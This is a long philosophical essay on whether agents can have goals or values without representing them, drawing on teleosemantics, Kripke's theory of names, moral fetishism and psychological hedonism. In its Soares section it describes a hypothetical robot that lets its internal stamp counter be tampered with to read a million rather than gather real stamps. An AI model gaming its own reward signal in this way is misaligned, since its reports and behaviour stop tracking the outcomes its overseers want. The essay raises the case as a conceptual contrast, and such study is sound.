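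Function-based accounts of the mind do not require a program. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, David Papineau explains that the purpose of a thing is to do B if and only if it is there now because some past process selected things that did B. A desire has many effects, including some that nobody wanted, such as ice cream on a shirt. Its purpose is the effect that caused it, or the ability to form it, to be selected. Selection can happen through learning as well as through genes. A pigeon that presses a bar because pressing has brought it food in the past is pressing in order to get food.

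The standard example is magnetotactic bacteria, which contain tiny magnets and swim along the lines of the earth's magnetic field. Frankel describes some that keep swimming north in a drop of water in the northern hemisphere. The field there also points downwards, so in a pond, following it north takes them away from the oxygen-rich surface. Feser (2010) sets out Fred Dretske's suggestion that the state of the magnets therefore means that oxygen-free water lies in that direction. If an experimenter holds a bar magnet nearby and a bacterium swims up into oxygen, it has made a mistake by the standard of reaching oxygen-free water, though not by the standard of lining up with the field.

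Ruth Millikan, who developed the function-based approach alongside Papineau, asks what the rest of the organism needs from such a state. DeLancey explains in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* that, on a purely causal theory, the magnets indicate north, but north is of no use to the bacterium, which benefits from getting away from oxygen.

In Papineau's general scheme (*Teleosemantics*, 2016), a state R leads to behaviour B, and the system that uses R has the function of achieving an end E. R represents whatever condition C would ensure that B achieves E. In the bacterium, R is the alignment of the magnets, B is swimming along the field, E is reaching suitable water, and C is that suitable water lies in that direction.

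So the bacterium does contain a representation, but it represents where the water is, not that the water is the goal. Selection gives the bacterium its goal, and the content of R depends on that goal. Papineau says something similar about people, whose beliefs function to help satisfy whatever desires they act with. A human desire is still a state inside a person, but on this account it can be a desire for water even if the person has no description or picture of water.

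The person who attributes a goal to an agent may not know what the goal is. According to the American Society for Microbiology's *How Magnetotactic Bacteria Power Biomedical Innovation*, the magnetic field helps some of these bacteria stay where there is a little oxygen but not too much. One biologist quoted there says the "best guess" is that they use the field as a guide. If that is right, Dretske was wrong to describe the goal of those bacteria as an "oxygen-free" environment. Biologists revised their view of the goal, which required no change in the bacteria.

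### Knowledge in the maker

Aquinas considered things that tend towards an end without knowing it. The third objection in *Whether knowledge is a cause of love?* is that all things have love but not all have knowledge, so love cannot require knowledge. "Love" here includes what he calls natural love, such as the tendency of a heavy body to fall. He replies that a kind of knowledge does cause natural love, but that this knowledge is in God, who created the nature of these things, and not in the things themselves.

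A goal can be represented in the agent, nowhere at all, or in someone other than the agent. The torpedo is a modern example of the third case. Its engineers know what a ship is, and they built the torpedo to find one. If the ship's crew throws a noisemaker overboard and the torpedo chases that instead, its feedback is working perfectly and it reaches the source of the sound. It has still failed, because the engineers had a ship in mind.

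Unlike a gun, which somebody has to aim, the torpedo would keep correcting its course even if everyone who wanted the ship sunk had died. This is a reply to the objection that sinking ships is the engineers' goal and not the torpedo's, just as a gun has no goal of its own. Aquinas also thinks natural things have tendencies of their own, which they owe to their maker.

Natural selection involves no such knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* notes that most accounts of purpose in biology since Darwin are naturalistic, unlike nineteenth-century views that grounded purpose in theology. Magnetotactic bacteria evolved to swim toward low-oxygen water because those that happened to swim that way left more descendants, without anyone having that destination in mind. Function-based accounts therefore remove representation from the origin of goals, whereas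 Aquinas only moves it from the agent to God.

But natural selection, unlike a maker, has no intention that could settle which of two things is the goal. Engineers can intend their torpedo to find ships rather than noise, even if every ship they have come across was noisy. With selection, if two things have always gone together in a species' past, the same individuals survive and reproduce whichever of the two we call the goal.

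### Having a goal and caring about it

Even if a torpedo has the goal of hitting a ship, it feels no disappointment when it misses. Jaworska counts motivation, fears and reliefs among the parts of caring, and the torpedo has at most something like the motivation.

Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers lay, and biologists sometimes say the workers do this because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha defends this way of talking as shorthand for the behaviour's evolutionary function, but he adds that the bee does not really want anything, because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid.

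A defender can answer that caring comes in degrees. Dennett says there is "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world. If an agent noticed everything that affected a child and never stopped trying new ways to help her, it might seem arbitrary to say that it had a goal but didn't care.

But behaviour of this kind can mislead. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach prey they can no longer see, as if they had planned a route, but according to Okasha, experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a stricter test. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting out of habit. To be pursuing a goal, it must be sensitive both to whether the food is still worth having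 and to whether pressing still produces it. Dickinson argues that rats pass. But Okasha thinks the second part requires a mental representation of how the food depends on the lever, so the test does little to support the view that an agent can have goals without representations.

Jaworska's conditions raise the same difficulty. Someone who fears that a child will get worse must have that outcome in mind. The features that would turn a goal into caring seem to require representation.

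A hungry newborn may be the best example of valuing something without representing it. She cries, searches for the breast and calms down once she has fed, so she has feelings as well as a goal. She presumably has no idea of nourishment. On a function-based account, her hunger is still for nourishment, and if being hungry in this way is a form of valuing, she values something she cannot think of. Opponents will reply that she values the taste of milk or the feeling of being full, and that these feelings only serve to get her nourished. Whether the example succeeds depends on which of these is her goal.

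### Which goal it is

Okasha argues that a process's actual behaviour is consistent with many different goals. Dennett himself makes this point about thermostats. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so we can say only that it "wants" some quantity to go up or down.

Behaviour and function can also point to different goals. The philosopher Larry Wright discussed freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over a day. Experiments with artificial lamps would show that they keep the light around them fairly constant, so Wright says this is their goal. He took the movement's function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks it is more likely something like avoiding predators. Either way, the plankton respond to light as a proxy, and an observer who went by behaviour alone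 would mistake it for the target.

Looking only at function doesn't remove the problem. The bacterium's ancestors lined up with the field, swam down, reached suitable water and survived. Each of these steps helped them reproduce, so the function could be any of them. Feser reports that Dretske considered this indeterminacy a more serious problem than extending his theory beyond biological needs. The usual example is a frog that snaps at flies and other small dark things. PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* calls the indeterminacy the main objection to function-based theories. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve it over thirty years and concludes that none has been satisfactory.

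Defenders can narrow the choice of interpretations. Dennett would give the thermostat more connections to the world. It could have an eye that recognises shivering people, a way of being told how cold the room is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. It could also choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to use the same device to control a train, until in practice only one interpretation is left. This works, but the additions also go a long way towards making the device represent the room it heats.

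Papineau narrows the choice by appealing to *specific* functions. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. Pumping also helps supply the body with oxygen, but the heart still performs its function if the lungs fail. Similarly, the specific function of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and the desire has performed that function even if a damaged stomach means the water does no good. A parent's desire for a daughter's wellbeing can likewise be fulfilled if she is healthy, happy and childless, although evolution favoured such desires because they led to descendants.

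However, the specific function of a part is its most immediate effect, which may be only a proxy. The most immediate effect of the bacterium's magnets is to line it up with the field. If we ask instead, as Millikan does, what the rest of the organism needs, the answer is suitable water. Papineau could reply that we should look at the whole swimming system, not just the magnets. That gives the more sensible answer, but the goal then depends on how we divide the organism into parts, and it isn't obvious that selection settles this. It is similarly unclear why the goal of thirst is water in the body and not, a moment earlier, something cool and wet in the mouth.

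Okasha concludes that if goals are objective at all, what goal-directed processes have in common is probably an inner representation of the goal, which may be unconscious. That conclusion would mean giving up most of the position that a goal needs no representation. Dennett would rather accept that two interpretations are sometimes equally good and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

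The claim that an agent can have a goal without representing it is easy to accept for bacteria but much harder for parents. Suppose a baby monitor is always quiet when the child is well and noisy when she isn't. A parent who values the child and one who values only the quiet might then behave the same way for years, and selection would favour them equally over that time. But the first parent would still prefer a noisy monitor and a well child to a quiet monitor and a sick child, even if neither situation ever occurs.

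## The case that a name or a description is enough

A parent who would rather have a noisy monitor and a well child than a quiet monitor and a sick child needs some way of thinking about the child, but may not need a good one. On the third view, a thin representation is enough, one that carries very little information, such as a name, a description or the memory of a single meeting. This view goes further than Augustine's generic knowledge, because it allows people to care about something even when most of their beliefs about it are false.

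### Two ways of wanting a boat

Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, points out that "I want a sloop" can mean two things. In what he calls the relational sense, the speaker has a certain boat in mind. In the notional sense, the speaker wants "mere relief from slooplessness", and any sloop would do. The difference lies in where the words "there is" go:

- Relational: there is a sloop such that I wish to have it.
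- Notional: I wish that there is a sloop that I have.

Philosophers also call the first reading *de re* (about the thing) and the second *de dicto* (about what is said). Only the first requires the sloop to exist, so "someone is hunting a unicorn" can be true on the second reading even though there are no unicorns.

*Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) suggests that only the notional want requires the person to have the concept of a sloop. A child who has never heard the word can point at a sloop in the harbour and want that one, and it is still true that there is a sloop the child wants.

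The linguist Janet Fodor identified a third reading, which *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* illustrates with a man called Jules. Suppose a Big Kahuna burger is any burger with a slice of pineapple and yellow hibiscus sauce. Jules tries one without learning what it is and now craves any burger with those two toppings. He has no particular burger in mind and lacks the concept of a Big Kahuna burger, but it is fair to say that he wants one, because he wants a burger with the features that define it.

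### Caring about someone by name

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* argues against the idea that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's description of its bearer. Many people know nothing about Richard Feynman except that he was a physicist. Murray Gell-Mann was a physicist too, but when these people say "Feynman" they mean Feynman. A description can also fit the wrong person. Many people know Kurt Gödel only as the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. If the description theory were right, these people would mean Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thinks they would mean Gödel and believe something false about him.

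On Kripke's alternative, parents name a baby and talk about the baby to their friends, who pass the name on. Each new speaker intends to use the name for the same person as the speaker they got it from. Kamp (2022), in *The Links of Causal Chains*, describes the users of a name as a group that starts with the people who introduced it and grows as speakers pass it on. In principle the reference stays the same even though the group's members constantly change, but sometimes it shifts. Gareth Evans's example was "Madagascar", which named part of the African mainland until Europeans misunderstood and applied it to the island.

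Kripke's argument about language extends to caring. Suppose a woman in Canada hears about a young cousin in Chile, Tomás, whom she never meets. Because of a mix-up in the family's letters, she thinks he is a shy boy who plays the violin. In fact Tomás is loud and plays football, and the shy violinist is his schoolfriend. When she hears that Tomás is in hospital, she worries. Almost everything she believes about him fits the friend better, but she wants Tomás to recover, and news that the friend is healthy would not comfort her.

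The chain of letters explains why her worry is about Tomás, but not why she worries. Someone who overhears the name "Feynman" in a market can refer to Feynman without caring about him. Evans would also deny that a name is enough even to think about a person. The example does not refute him, because the woman also knows a few true things, such as that Tomás is her cousin and is in hospital. People who care about someone nearly always know something like this about them. The case does show that people can care about the right person even when most of their beliefs about that person are wrong.

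Ron Mallon and colleagues argue that experiments on Kripke's Gödel story undermine philosophical arguments that rely on the causal theory of names. Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson reply in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma* that these experiments don't really bear on the dispute about names, and that the Gödel story matters much less to it than the critics suppose. The example of the cousin in Chile doesn't depend on the Gödel story either, and anyone who has been badly wrong about a relative has met a milder version of the case.

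### The stranger on the train

People can also value something without having a name for it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions and her hopes and fears for them. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will not last.

Some desires apply only while the person still has them. Parfit may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still feels like swimming then. His desire that the stranger succeed has no such condition. If she succeeds ten years later, after he has forgotten the journey, things will have turned out as he wanted.

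*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the same book, contains a companion case. Parfit meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. The stranger is later cured, but Parfit never hears of it. He uses the case against the theory that a person's life goes better whenever any of their desires is fulfilled, because it is implausible that the cure makes his own life better. In making this objection, he assumes that his desire was fulfilled even though he never learned of the cure.

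His representation of the woman on the train determines whom he cares about, but it may not determine what he wants for her. Suppose her ambition was to become a judge, but she gives up law and flourishes as a pianist. He got what he wanted if he wanted her life to go well, but not if he wanted her to achieve the ambition she told him about. His thoughts may never have been definite enough to determine which of these he wanted.

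### One man at the beach and in a brown hat

Thin representations also let someone care about a thing under one description and not under another. Lois Lane can want to kiss Superman without wanting to kiss Clark Kent. Quine's example is Ralph, who has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and takes him for a spy. Ralph has also seen a grey-haired man at the beach, whom he thinks of as a pillar of the community. He doesn't know that they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt.

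In Quine's example, it is hard to say whether Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy. Quine separates believing a whole proposition from believing something *of* a person, and the choice of description matters only for the first. Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, and also believes of him that he isn't. This doesn't mean Ralph contradicts himself, because he does not believe of anyone that he both is and is not a spy.

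Quine says that wishing works in the same way. Suppose Ralph wants the man in the brown hat to go to prison and wishes the man at the beach a happy retirement. Both men are Ortcutt, so Ralph wishes him both good and ill, and the two wishes cannot both come true. There is no simple answer to whether Ralph cares about Ortcutt. When Ralph finds out, he will probably give up one of the wishes, and his choice will show something about what he cared about. If he cared mainly about spying, he will still want Ortcutt to go to prison, however kind Ortcutt seemed at the beach.

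### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong. Everyone he knows would call it stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. Huck looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, fails to find one, and decides to turn him in. When he gets the chance, he can't go through with it, and he decides he is a weak-willed boy who may as well stay bad.

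Jonathan Bennett thinks Huck is merely soft-hearted and cannot bear to see a man in chains. On Arpaly's reading, in *Moral Worth*, Huck constantly sees on the raft that Jim is a person like himself, with the same language, the same superstitions and much the same ignorance. Huck never reasons about this, but it changes how he treats Jim. He even apologises to him once, which was unthinkable in a society that regarded black men as less than human. If seeing Jim as a person is why Huck can't turn him in, Huck is responding to Jim's personhood, which is part of what makes helping him right. According to Arpaly, the belief that he is doing right isn't "anywhere in his head".

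On Arpaly's reading, Huckleberry Finn perceives Jim as a person, so his case does not show that people can value things without representing them. Huck just doesn't think of helping Jim as "right". He resembles Jules, who wants the pineapple and sauce on a burger without knowing what the burger is called.

Arpaly also describes the reverse case. Ron is an extremist who believes that killing is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, and refrains only because he wants to do the right thing. Ron has the description that Huck lacks, and it leads him to the right act, but he is insensitive to everything that makes killing Tamara wrong.

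Sliwa (2016) argues that an action has moral worth only if the agent is concerned to do what is right and knows that the action is right, and on Arpaly's reading Huck doesn't know this. But Sliwa and Arpaly disagree about whether Huck deserves praise, and Sliwa could deny that his action has moral worth while still accepting that he cares about Jim.

### Wanting whatever is right

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a good person should not be moved only by a desire, in the notional sense, to do whatever is right. He was arguing against externalism, the view that judging an act right does not by itself motivate anyone. Suppose a lifelong libertarian loses an argument with a friend, concludes that it is right to vote for the social democrats, and becomes motivated to do so. If the new judgement doesn't supply the motive, Smith thinks the externalist can explain it only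 by a standing desire to do whatever is right, which the libertarian now believes means voting for a different party.

He calls such a desire a fetish. Suppose a man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. He believes it is right to save his wife and wants to do whatever is right, so he wants to save her. A good husband would want to save her for her own sake, but she is only incidental to this man's thinking.

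*Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* gives a reason to think something is wrong with this desire. Being tall means having enough height, and tallness doesn't itself have a height. Similarly, rightness may be just a measure of how far moral reasons support an act. Someone who wants rightness as such then wants "the measure and not what is measured". On this account, the fetishist makes the same mistake as a parent who wants a good number on the baby's weight chart.

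Lillehammer replies that the drowning case proves less than Smith needs, because nobody in it changes their values. He gives several cases in which wanting to do whatever is right seems admirable, or at least forgivable:

- A man who always thought morality undemanding comes to believe that it requires him to sacrifice everything he has. He does so because it is right, before he has come to care directly about what the sacrifice is for.
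- A woman who is tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. For the moment she is indifferent to her husband's feelings, and only her standing desire to do right keeps her from having an affair.
- A father learns that his son is a murderer and will be executed if he tells the police. He tells them because it is right. Lillehammer doesn't see why goodness should require an underived desire to send one's son to his death.

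The woman at the party is the least convincing of these examples. Arpaly objects in *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways* that people can care about something while feeling nothing, as when they are asleep. So the woman may still care about her husband's feelings on an evening when she feels nothing for him. A defender of Smith could also say that the father cares about justice or about the victim, neither of which amounts to wanting his son dead.

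The man who changes his mind about sacrifice is the better example. People who suspect that their moral views are mistaken need a way to aim at what they have not yet identified, and "whatever is right" gives them one, even if their views are badly mistaken. As Arpaly notes, people talked about gravity before Einstein despite having very different beliefs about it, and Kant was still talking about morality when he condemned selling one's hair. Smith's charge seems fair against someone who has no other moral desire, but much less persuasive against someone who loves his wife and also wants to know if he is going wrong. Zhang (2021), however, holds that people moved even partly by this desire are still fetishists, while Bosco (2025) has challenged Smith's argument again.

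### The brain in the vat

If a thin representation depends on a link to the outside world, then an agent without that link cannot have one. Hilary Putnam drew this conclusion in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagined brains that have always been in a vat of nutrients, while a computer feeds them the experiences of an ordinary life. Such a brain can think the words "there is a vat", but neither it nor anyone it learned the word from has ever encountered a real vat as something to talk about. On Putnam's account, its word "vat" refers at most to the vats in its simulated world, or to the electrical signals that produce them.

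The brain therefore cannot want to leave the real vat by thinking "I want to get out of this vat". If it thinks "I don't want to be in a vat", its desire is already satisfied, because it isn't in one of the simulated vats. It can imagine every detail of its situation and still fail to think of it, whereas the cousin in Canada could worry about Tomás despite being wrong about almost everything.

This limit doesn't apply to every brain in a vat. A brain removed from a skull last night learned the word "vat" in the usual way, so it can want to get out of one. Even a brain that has always been in a vat might acquire the word if an engineer outside began talking to it about the equipment, since that would start the kind of chain Kripke describes.

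A more general description might also help. Thomas Nagel replied to Putnam that a sceptic can say he may lack the concepts needed to think the truth about what he is. A brain in a vat could think this too, and could want its situation to be different. This works only if general notions such as "concept" and "truth", unlike "vat", don't need contact with things outside the vat. The brain could then want to escape from something without being able to say what it is.

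### Placeholders

"Whatever would be best for me" is a description of this general kind, and people can use it with no idea of what would be best for them. Which life it describes depends on which theory of a good life is true. Parfit discusses John Rawls's example of a man who, knowing all the facts, would rather count blades of grass than make useful discoveries in mathematics. This man should count grass if the best life for a person is the one they would prefer when fully informed, but perhaps he should do mathematics if some things are good for people whether they want them or not. A man who wants whatever is best for him wants one of these lives, and he may not be able to tell which.

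That desire is coherent, but it gives him little guidance. Until he adds some view about what makes a life good, it can't help him choose between the lawn and the library, and he can't be pleased or disappointed with how things are going. At most, it gives him a reason to find out what a good life is. If valuing has to guide choice and feeling, someone with only a placeholder has something to value but barely values it.

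Placeholders also make it easy to redescribe a desire. Parfit imagines an exile who cannot communicate with his children and wants their lives to go well. The exile might say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children's lives go well. Parfit denies that this is a desire about the exile himself, although it sounds like one. Similarly, when Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius.

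### Experiences nobody can imagine beforehand

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some things a description is not enough. Someone who has never tasted durian fruit cannot know what it tastes like from being told, so Paul argues that they can't assign a value to tasting it based on what the experience is like. She thinks the same is true of having a first child, because people who try to decide by imagining what parenthood will be like for them are trying to value an experience they cannot imagine.

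Richard Pettigrew replied that people can be uncertain about their own values, just as they can be about the weather. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that durian will be worth 10 to them and a 40 percent chance that it will be worth −5. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so they should try it if the alternative is worth less. They have assigned a value to "whatever durian tastes like to me" without being able to imagine the taste.

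The reply works well for fruit. For parenthood, the probabilities would have to come largely from other people's reports, and Paul objects that people who choose this way let facts about strangers determine an intimate decision. But that objection is about how people ought to choose, and it doesn't show that the calculation fails. Her argument also concerns only the value of experiences. A couple may want there to be a child whose life goes well, which is not an experience of their own, and they can want this without knowing what parenthood will feel like.

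### A thin representation or a proxy

Two parents go to bed hoping for a night when the monitor is quiet. For one, this is shorthand for a night when the child is well, while the other wants the quiet itself. Both have the same words in mind, so we can't tell from the words whether a description is a thin representation of the target or a proxy that has taken its place.

One test is whether the agent would revise the description on learning that it picks out the wrong thing. If both parents learn that the battery is dead, the first stops hoping for quiet and goes upstairs, while the second has no reason to get up. The woman in Canada also passes, because on learning that Tomás has never touched a violin, she changes what she believes about him and doesn't start worrying about his friend instead.

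Arpaly uses a similar "litmus test" for moral motives. Diana cares about morality as such, while Deirdre cares about the things that make acts right, such as people's wellbeing. A clever book convinces both of them that morality requires something they have rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre still refuses, and might say that if refusing is wrong, she doesn't want to be right. Each woman keeps what she values and gives up what was only a description of it.

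When a name and a description turn out to pick out different people, someone may keep the description and give up the name. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane loves Christian, who she believes wrote some beautiful letters. Years after Christian's death, she discovers that Cyrano wrote them and realises that Cyrano was the man she loved. The description "the man who wrote these letters" identified him better than the name "Christian" did.

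The test applies only if the agent has another way to identify the right thing, since otherwise the agent could not learn that a description picks out the wrong one. The parent has a memory of the child upstairs, and Roxane has the letters. If Diana's only moral idea were "whatever is right", she could never discover that it picked out the wrong acts, because she would have nothing to check it against.

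It can also be hard to tell a correction from a change of heart. Parfit imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice and then losing interest because of some new passion. He has stopped wanting to save Venice, which is different from discovering that "saving Venice" was a poor description of what he wanted. A parent who goes upstairs on hearing about the battery might have cared about the child all along or might have begun to care just then. Asking how the parent now judges the past can help tell which. Suppose the monitor was also quiet last Tuesday, when the child had a fever. A parent who cared all along will now think that Tuesday went badly by the standard they already had. A parent who used to want only quiet may be sorry about the fever, but will have to admit that they got what they wanted that day.

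## The case that only the inner signal is ever valued

When the baby monitor's battery dies, one parent goes upstairs and seems to want the child to be well, while another stays put and seems to want quiet. According to the fourth position, neither has ever valued anything outside their own head. Both want relief, which the first gets from believing that the child is well and the second gets from silence.

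### Psychological hedonism

Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the absence of their own pain. On this view, they want other things, such as their children's health, only as means to those ends. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, suggests that few psychological hedonists regard this as a necessary truth. Most take it to be a fact about human beings that experiments could confirm. John Stuart Mill may be an exception, since he called it impossible to desire anything except in proportion to how pleasant the idea of it is.

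The best argument for the view starts from Aquinas's point that a good moves people only through something in their own minds. The hedonist adds that a thought can't move anyone without a feeling. If a parent felt no worry, the thought that their child has a fever would affect them no more than the thought that it is raining in Lima. Worry gets the parent out of bed, and going upstairs to the child relieves it. The hedonist concludes that the parent goes upstairs for the relief.

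An old newspaper story about Abraham Lincoln makes the same point. Lincoln had just told a fellow passenger in a coach that all people act from selfishness when he saw a sow whose piglets were drowning. He stopped the coach and pulled them out. When the passenger asked how that was selfish, Lincoln answered that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there.

One could argue in the same way that an agent values only reward, or only its own belief that things are well, rather than only pleasure. Any agent has to choose by comparing its own inner states, so it may seem that it can aim only for an inner state it rates highly.

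### Neurons that discard the amount

*Do Humans Want Things*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a neuroscientific version of this worry, starting with vision. When someone walks from a windowless room into sunlight, the light from a friend's shirt may become a million times stronger, but the shirt looks the same. Retinal cells signal how far the light differs from the local average, and the absolute intensity is lost before any signal reaches the brain. According to the essay, neurons in the parietal and orbitofrontal cortex similarly encode value relative to a reference point.

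Suppose a neuron fires up to 20 times a second. If a monkey's options range from 0 to 4 drops of juice, an offer of 2 drops makes the neuron fire 10 times a second. If the options range from 0 to 10 drops, the same offer makes it fire only 4 times a second. So we can't tell from the firing rate alone how much juice is on offer. If the brain encodes value only in this way, it is unclear how a desire could be for 2 drops of juice, or any other quantity in the outside world.

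The essay also cites an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and offered them a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. When they described the certain outcome as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same outcome as 400 people dying, 22 percent chose it. People's choices seemed to follow the description rather than the state of the world.

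A commenter objected that people can care about things they don't directly sense. He cares whether he has $2 or $2,000,000 in the bank, although his nervous system has no connection to the bank's computers. He also cares whether his wife loves him, which he can only infer. The essayist replied that this was the puzzle, since it is unclear how people can value something if their brains don't encode value for it. He later narrowed his claim to one mechanism, which discards information about the absolute intensity of a stimulus and so cannot encode value for that intensity.

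The narrower claim is much less threatening. The person with the bank account represents the balance as a number, which does not shrink when other numbers are nearby. The thought is still about $2,000, even if the feeling of having $2,000 depends on whether the neighbours have more.

The example of the eye also supports the opposite conclusion. As another commenter pointed out, vision tracks objects better by discarding information about the lighting. The shirt looks the same indoors and outdoors because the visual system filters out the change in the light reaching the eye and preserves a fact about the shirt.

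Hayden and Niv also dispute the premise in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They accept that the activity of many neurons varies with how much an animal values an option, but deny that this shows that any neurons' function is to encode value. If they are right, the way those neurons adjust to a range of options tells us little about what anyone wants. The framing experiment shows that people's preferences are inconsistent, but not that they wanted a feeling. People in both groups could have cared about the 600 people and been confused about how to help them.

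### Butler's reply

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave the classic reply to hedonism in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that eating food is more enjoyable than swallowing a stone because people have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure of getting something presupposes a desire for that thing, so the desire cannot have been for the pleasure. Likewise, riding on would have troubled Lincoln only if he already cared about the piglets.

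The philosopher Elliott Sober objected in the 1990s that someone might want pleasure, believe that eating brings it, and therefore want to eat. The desire for food would then come before the pleasure of eating, as Butler said, but the person would still want food for the sake of pleasure. Some pleasures also need no earlier desire, such as enjoying the smell of bread from a doorway when one was thinking about something else.

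Heathwood holds, roughly, that a sensation is pleasant if and only if the person having it wants to be feeling it for its own sake. Pleasure then depends on desire in every case, including the smell of bread, which may seem to help Butler, but these desires are for sensations. In one of Heathwood's examples, he wants to walk into the pub to order a beer, to order it so he can drink it, and to drink it so he can taste it. He can give no further reason for wanting the taste. A hedonist could accept this explanation of why he goes to the pub.

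Butler's reply works better for pleasures that aren't sensations. Heathwood says he is pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series, although he feels no pleasant sensation as he says it. A hedonist might say that Heathwood wanted them to win only so that he could be pleased about it. But he would be pleased only if he cared who won, and he can't make himself care by noticing that caring would be enjoyable. Most people could enjoy tonight's results in a foreign basketball league if they cared about them, but knowing this doesn't make them care.

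Butler does not refute hedonism, because some desires may be for pleasure alone. But Lincoln's feeling better afterwards doesn't show that he rescued the piglets to feel better.

### The robot and its stamps

In *The Stamp Collector*, Soares (2015) replies to the more general argument that agents can aim only at their own inner states. In his parable, some naive philosophers find a robot that always chooses whichever trade will leave it with the most stamps. They then learn that the robot is run by a computer in its head, which gets information about the world only through a few sensors. They conclude that the robot can't be trying to get stamps, because the stamps are outside its head, and that it must be trying to raise a stamp counter in its memory.

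Soares finds two mistakes in this argument. First, the philosophers imagine a little agent inside the robot who can reach the counter but not the stamps. The program has no more direct access to its own memory chips than to its inventory, and it affects both only by running. Second, the philosophers haven't explained how the robot chooses. Saying that it chooses stamps by choosing a high counter only replaces one unexplained choice with another.

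A proper explanation describes what the program does. The program uses its sensors to build a model of the world, including an estimate of how many stamps the robot has. For each available action, it predicts how many stamps the robot would have afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest prediction.

Someone could instead build a robot that predicts what its counter will read after each action and picks the action with the highest reading. The two robots behave the same way while the counter is accurate, but they choose differently if someone offers to tamper with it. Suppose one action brings 10 real stamps and adds 10 to the counter, while another brings no stamps and sets the counter to a million. The first robot picks the action that brings 10 stamps, while the second lets the counter be tampered with because a million is the higher reading.

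The first robot uses its current prediction to judge what each action would do to its inventory. One might object that it is still maximising something in its head, namely that prediction. But if it were choosing actions to make its later predictions highest, it would also accept the tampering, which would lead it to predict a million stamps from then on. Similarly, someone who uses a map to get to Leeds relies on the map at every turn without trying to reach a place on the map.

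Butler and Soares both identify a confusion between the inner state an agent uses to value something and the thing it values. An agent can't choose without using some inner state, but that doesn't mean it chooses the state. In 1930, the philosopher Moritz Schlick made a related distinction between finding an idea pleasant and having an idea of something pleasant. A parent may go upstairs because the thought of a comfortable child is pleasant, but that thought is about the child, so Mill's remark about pleasant ideas doesn't imply that people desire only pleasure.

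A commenter on *Do Humans Want Things* proposed identifying an agent's goal as whatever it considers when it works out what its actions would change. A parent deciding whether to call a doctor considers how the call would affect the child, not how it would affect the way news of the child reaches the parent. The news influences the decision, but the parent is not trying to change the news.

The parable shows only that an agent with nothing but sensors and a model *can* pursue stamps, because Soares stipulates how his robot works. In his second story, the philosophers observe people and decide that they maximise pleasure. When a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child, the philosophers suppose that she must have got an instant of pleasure from choosing to do so. Soares is right that this makes their theory impossible to refute. But people might still be built like the second robot,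 and only evidence about people can settle whether they are.

### The experience machine

The best-known attempt to supply such evidence is a thought experiment in Nozick (1974), *The Experience Machine*, about a machine that can give people any experience they desire. While floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, they would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asks whether one should plug in for life. If people want only pleasant experiences, they should all say yes.

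In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 percent) preferred reality to life in the machine.

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people are reluctant to plug into an experience machine just because they dislike giving up the life they have, a tendency known as status quo bias. In a study published in 2010, he reversed the scenario. He told 72 students, in three equal groups, to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in an experience machine, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent chose reality when they were told nothing about their real life, 13 percent when told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and 50 percent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.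 In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that such biases explain much of people's reluctance to plug in.

Each of these groups had only 24 students, so the true figure for Monaco could easily be 30 or 70 percent. The scenario also reverses the status quo bias, which now favors staying in the machine. And explaining the answers by status quo bias fits poorly with psychological hedonism, because half the students turned down a life of luxury to keep the one they knew. If they did so because it was theirs, they were not simply choosing the most pleasant life available.

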